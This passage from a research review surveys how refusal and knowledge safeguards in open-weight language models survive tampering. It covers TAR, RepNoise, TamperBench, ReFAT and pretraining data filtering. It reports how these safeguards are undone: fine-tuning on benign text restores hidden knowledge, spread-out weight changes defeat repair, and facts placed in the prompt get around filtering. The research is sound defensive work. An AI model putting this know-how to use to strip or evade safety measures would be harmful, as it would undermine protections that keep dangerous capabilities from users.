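*RefusalGuard* (2026) separates three things that may go wrong. Harmful prompts may activate the refusal directions less strongly, the directions themselves may change, or the new task may push the model along them. For a model with $k$ refusal directions, it measures the second change as

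$$\text{Drift}(B_0,B_t) = 1-\frac1k\,\bigl\lVert B_0^{\top}B_t\bigr\rVert_*,$$

where the columns of $B_0$ and $B_t$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the refusal directions before and after training, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Drift is 0 if the two sets span the same space and 1 if they are perpendicular to each other. With a single direction, it is 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity.

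Refusal can fail even when drift is low. A model could keep five refusal directions exactly where they were and still refuse nothing, because harmful prompts no longer activate them. The first of the three changes therefore needs its own measurement.

Fine-tuning can also shift the layer where the direction is easiest to find. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) tested whether the original model's direction still works after such a shift in a Llama-2-7b-chat model fine-tuned on medical data. Writing the original direction into the weights of the new layer lowered the success rate of optimised suffixes from 31% to 4%. This was a mild case, since the medical model refused every plain harmful request even before the repair.

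After harmful fine-tuning, restoring the refusal direction alone may not be enough to bring back refusal. When Lee and colleagues wrote the intact model's refusal direction back into the damaged part of Llama-3.1-8B, little refusal returned, although restoring the whole internal state had worked. In OLMo-2-13B, however, a one-dimensional summary of the intact state could restore refusal as well as the full state did. Models evidently differ in how much of refusal one direction captures.

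*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) constrains a model's behaviour during fine-tuning but leaves its internal mechanisms free to change. It keeps the model's confidence in a small set of safety-related tokens close to the original model's, so nobody needs to know which heads or directions produce the refusal.

Lee and colleagues also tried to remove the damage after fine-tuning. They split the change in each weight matrix into separate directions, ranked them by size and deleted the two largest. After short fine-tuning runs, this restored refusal to between 76% and 100% in four models. After longer training in Llama-3.1-8B, the repair brought refusal back to 35% of its normal rate. The repair failed completely when an attacker deliberately spread the change over more directions, which cut the share held by the two largest from about 60% to 15%, measured by squared size. Redundancy can therefore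 protect damage from removal, much as spreading refusal over many heads protects refusal from ablation.

### Training against simulated tampering

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can freeze layers, constrain training or repair the result. Someone who downloads the weights can skip all of this, so any protection must already be in the model at release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build it in by simulating attacks during training. Their method, TAR, fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage. It minimises

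$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model's weights after a simulated attack, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked copy is unsafe, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ penalises the loss of ordinary abilities. Calculating the exact gradient would mean tracing it back through every step of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it can apply the gradient measured on the attacked copy directly to the original.

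The main experiments concerned hazardous knowledge in Llama-3-8B. The test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where guessing gives 25%. The team fine-tuned the protected models in up to 26 different ways, usually for 500 steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where lower is safer:

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Best rival, average after attacks |
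|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 |

Accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, which is a high price for a general-purpose model.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

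TAR trains a model towards weights from which fine-tuning goes badly, so any strength it has comes from making the attacker's optimisation harder. Its objective does not require a second refusal mechanism or a second barrier to knowledge. Such an obstacle can be short-lived. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model simply to raise the attacker's loss, the loss jumped in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. A different loss function prevented progress at every step of the simulated attack.

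Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then reran three of the original attacks on the released biology model, using five random seeds for each. The TAR team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered about 45% accuracy. In the reruns, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected model's accuracy. Results varied widely between runs, and the original figures fell within the new range, so they were plausible. An average over many attacks hides this variation, which matters because an attacker needs only one successful run.

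The reruns also suggest that TAR resisted attacks by making the start of fine-tuning difficult, not by making the knowledge hard to reach. In the attacks it resisted best, the loss shot up during the first few steps and the gradients were extremely large. Qi and colleagues suspect that these early steps wrecked the model's performance. In runs without the instability, most of the knowledge returned.

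The knowledge also returned when the team fine-tuned the model on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone. That text contained none of the restricted material, so the model must have kept the knowledge. Qi and colleagues found the same with RepNoise, which tries to turn a model's internal representations of harmful text into noise. Its developers had reported that a model treated with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In the new tests, training on 100 benign examples largely restored the model's ability to give harmful answers.

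### A broader test of tampering

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for comparing such safeguards. The researchers applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models. They tried 40 versions of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result among the versions that lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than 10%. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the answers complied and how specific and convincing they were. Every model's highest score was above 0.74.

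Five of the 21 models were protected versions of Llama-3-8B, including ones trained with TAR, latent adversarial training and ReFAT. ReFAT is the most informative here because it trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. Its worst score was still above 0.74, which suggests that robustness to losing that direction does not carry over to other kinds of tampering.

This isn't a decisive test of redundancy. The worst score is taken across all nine attacks, and one of them disturbs the model's internal representations without changing its weights, although a form of fine-tuning was usually the most damaging. Brugere and colleagues' results suggest that ReFAT may also have moved refusal to a new direction without adding a second mechanism. The defences tested did not include fail-closed alignment or Huang and colleagues' head dropout.

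A worst-case score also does not show whether a safeguard slowed an attack. If redundancy doubled the number of steps needed to remove refusal, models with and without redundancy could still finish with the same score. *TamperTest* instead measures a model's behaviour throughout a fine-tuning run and uses an integral to compare tamper resistance. Applying that measurement to models with and without redundant refusal would test the argument that more mechanisms take longer to undo.

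### Knowledge that was never there

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed knowledge about biological threats from the pretraining data, which avoided the problem of hiding it in the trained model. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with such threats. Their strong filter deleted all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining set. A weaker version used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

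The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They then fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, 20 times the usual number of steps in TAR's tests. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, and showed no loss of general ability. The team estimates the advantage at more than tenfold, since several hundred steps or fewer have been enough to undo earlier safeguards.

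Fine-tuning on unrelated text shows the difference most clearly. The comparison models used circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, this protection quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of biological threats. TAR had failed the same kind of test. The filtered models passed because they had no hidden knowledge to recover, not because of redundancy or unstable training.

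An attacker therefore has to supply the missing facts. The long fine-tuning runs took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so computing power is a weak barrier. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to obtain and note that the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. Their evidence comes from fairly small models without chat training, tested with multiple-choice questions on one subject.

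A user can also put the missing facts into the prompt. Given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered model did. Adding circuit breaking prevented this until the team also fine-tuned the model, and no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and the supplied passage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists protection against this kind of retrieval as an unsolved problem when an attacker can change the weights. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) pursues the related goal of stopping a released model from learning a chosen capability from new data.

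Filtering pretraining data has no obvious equivalent for refusal. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or attempting to comply with harmful requests. Another team pretrained models on data filtered for harmful content, and these models were not consistently harder to fine-tune than unfiltered ones.

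A chat model can comply with a harmful request using the same general ability it uses to follow any other instruction. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work by Jain and others, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves those abilities intact. On that view, training several refusal mechanisms adds more wrappers. An attacker may have to train the model more to get through them, but does not have to restore any lost abilities.
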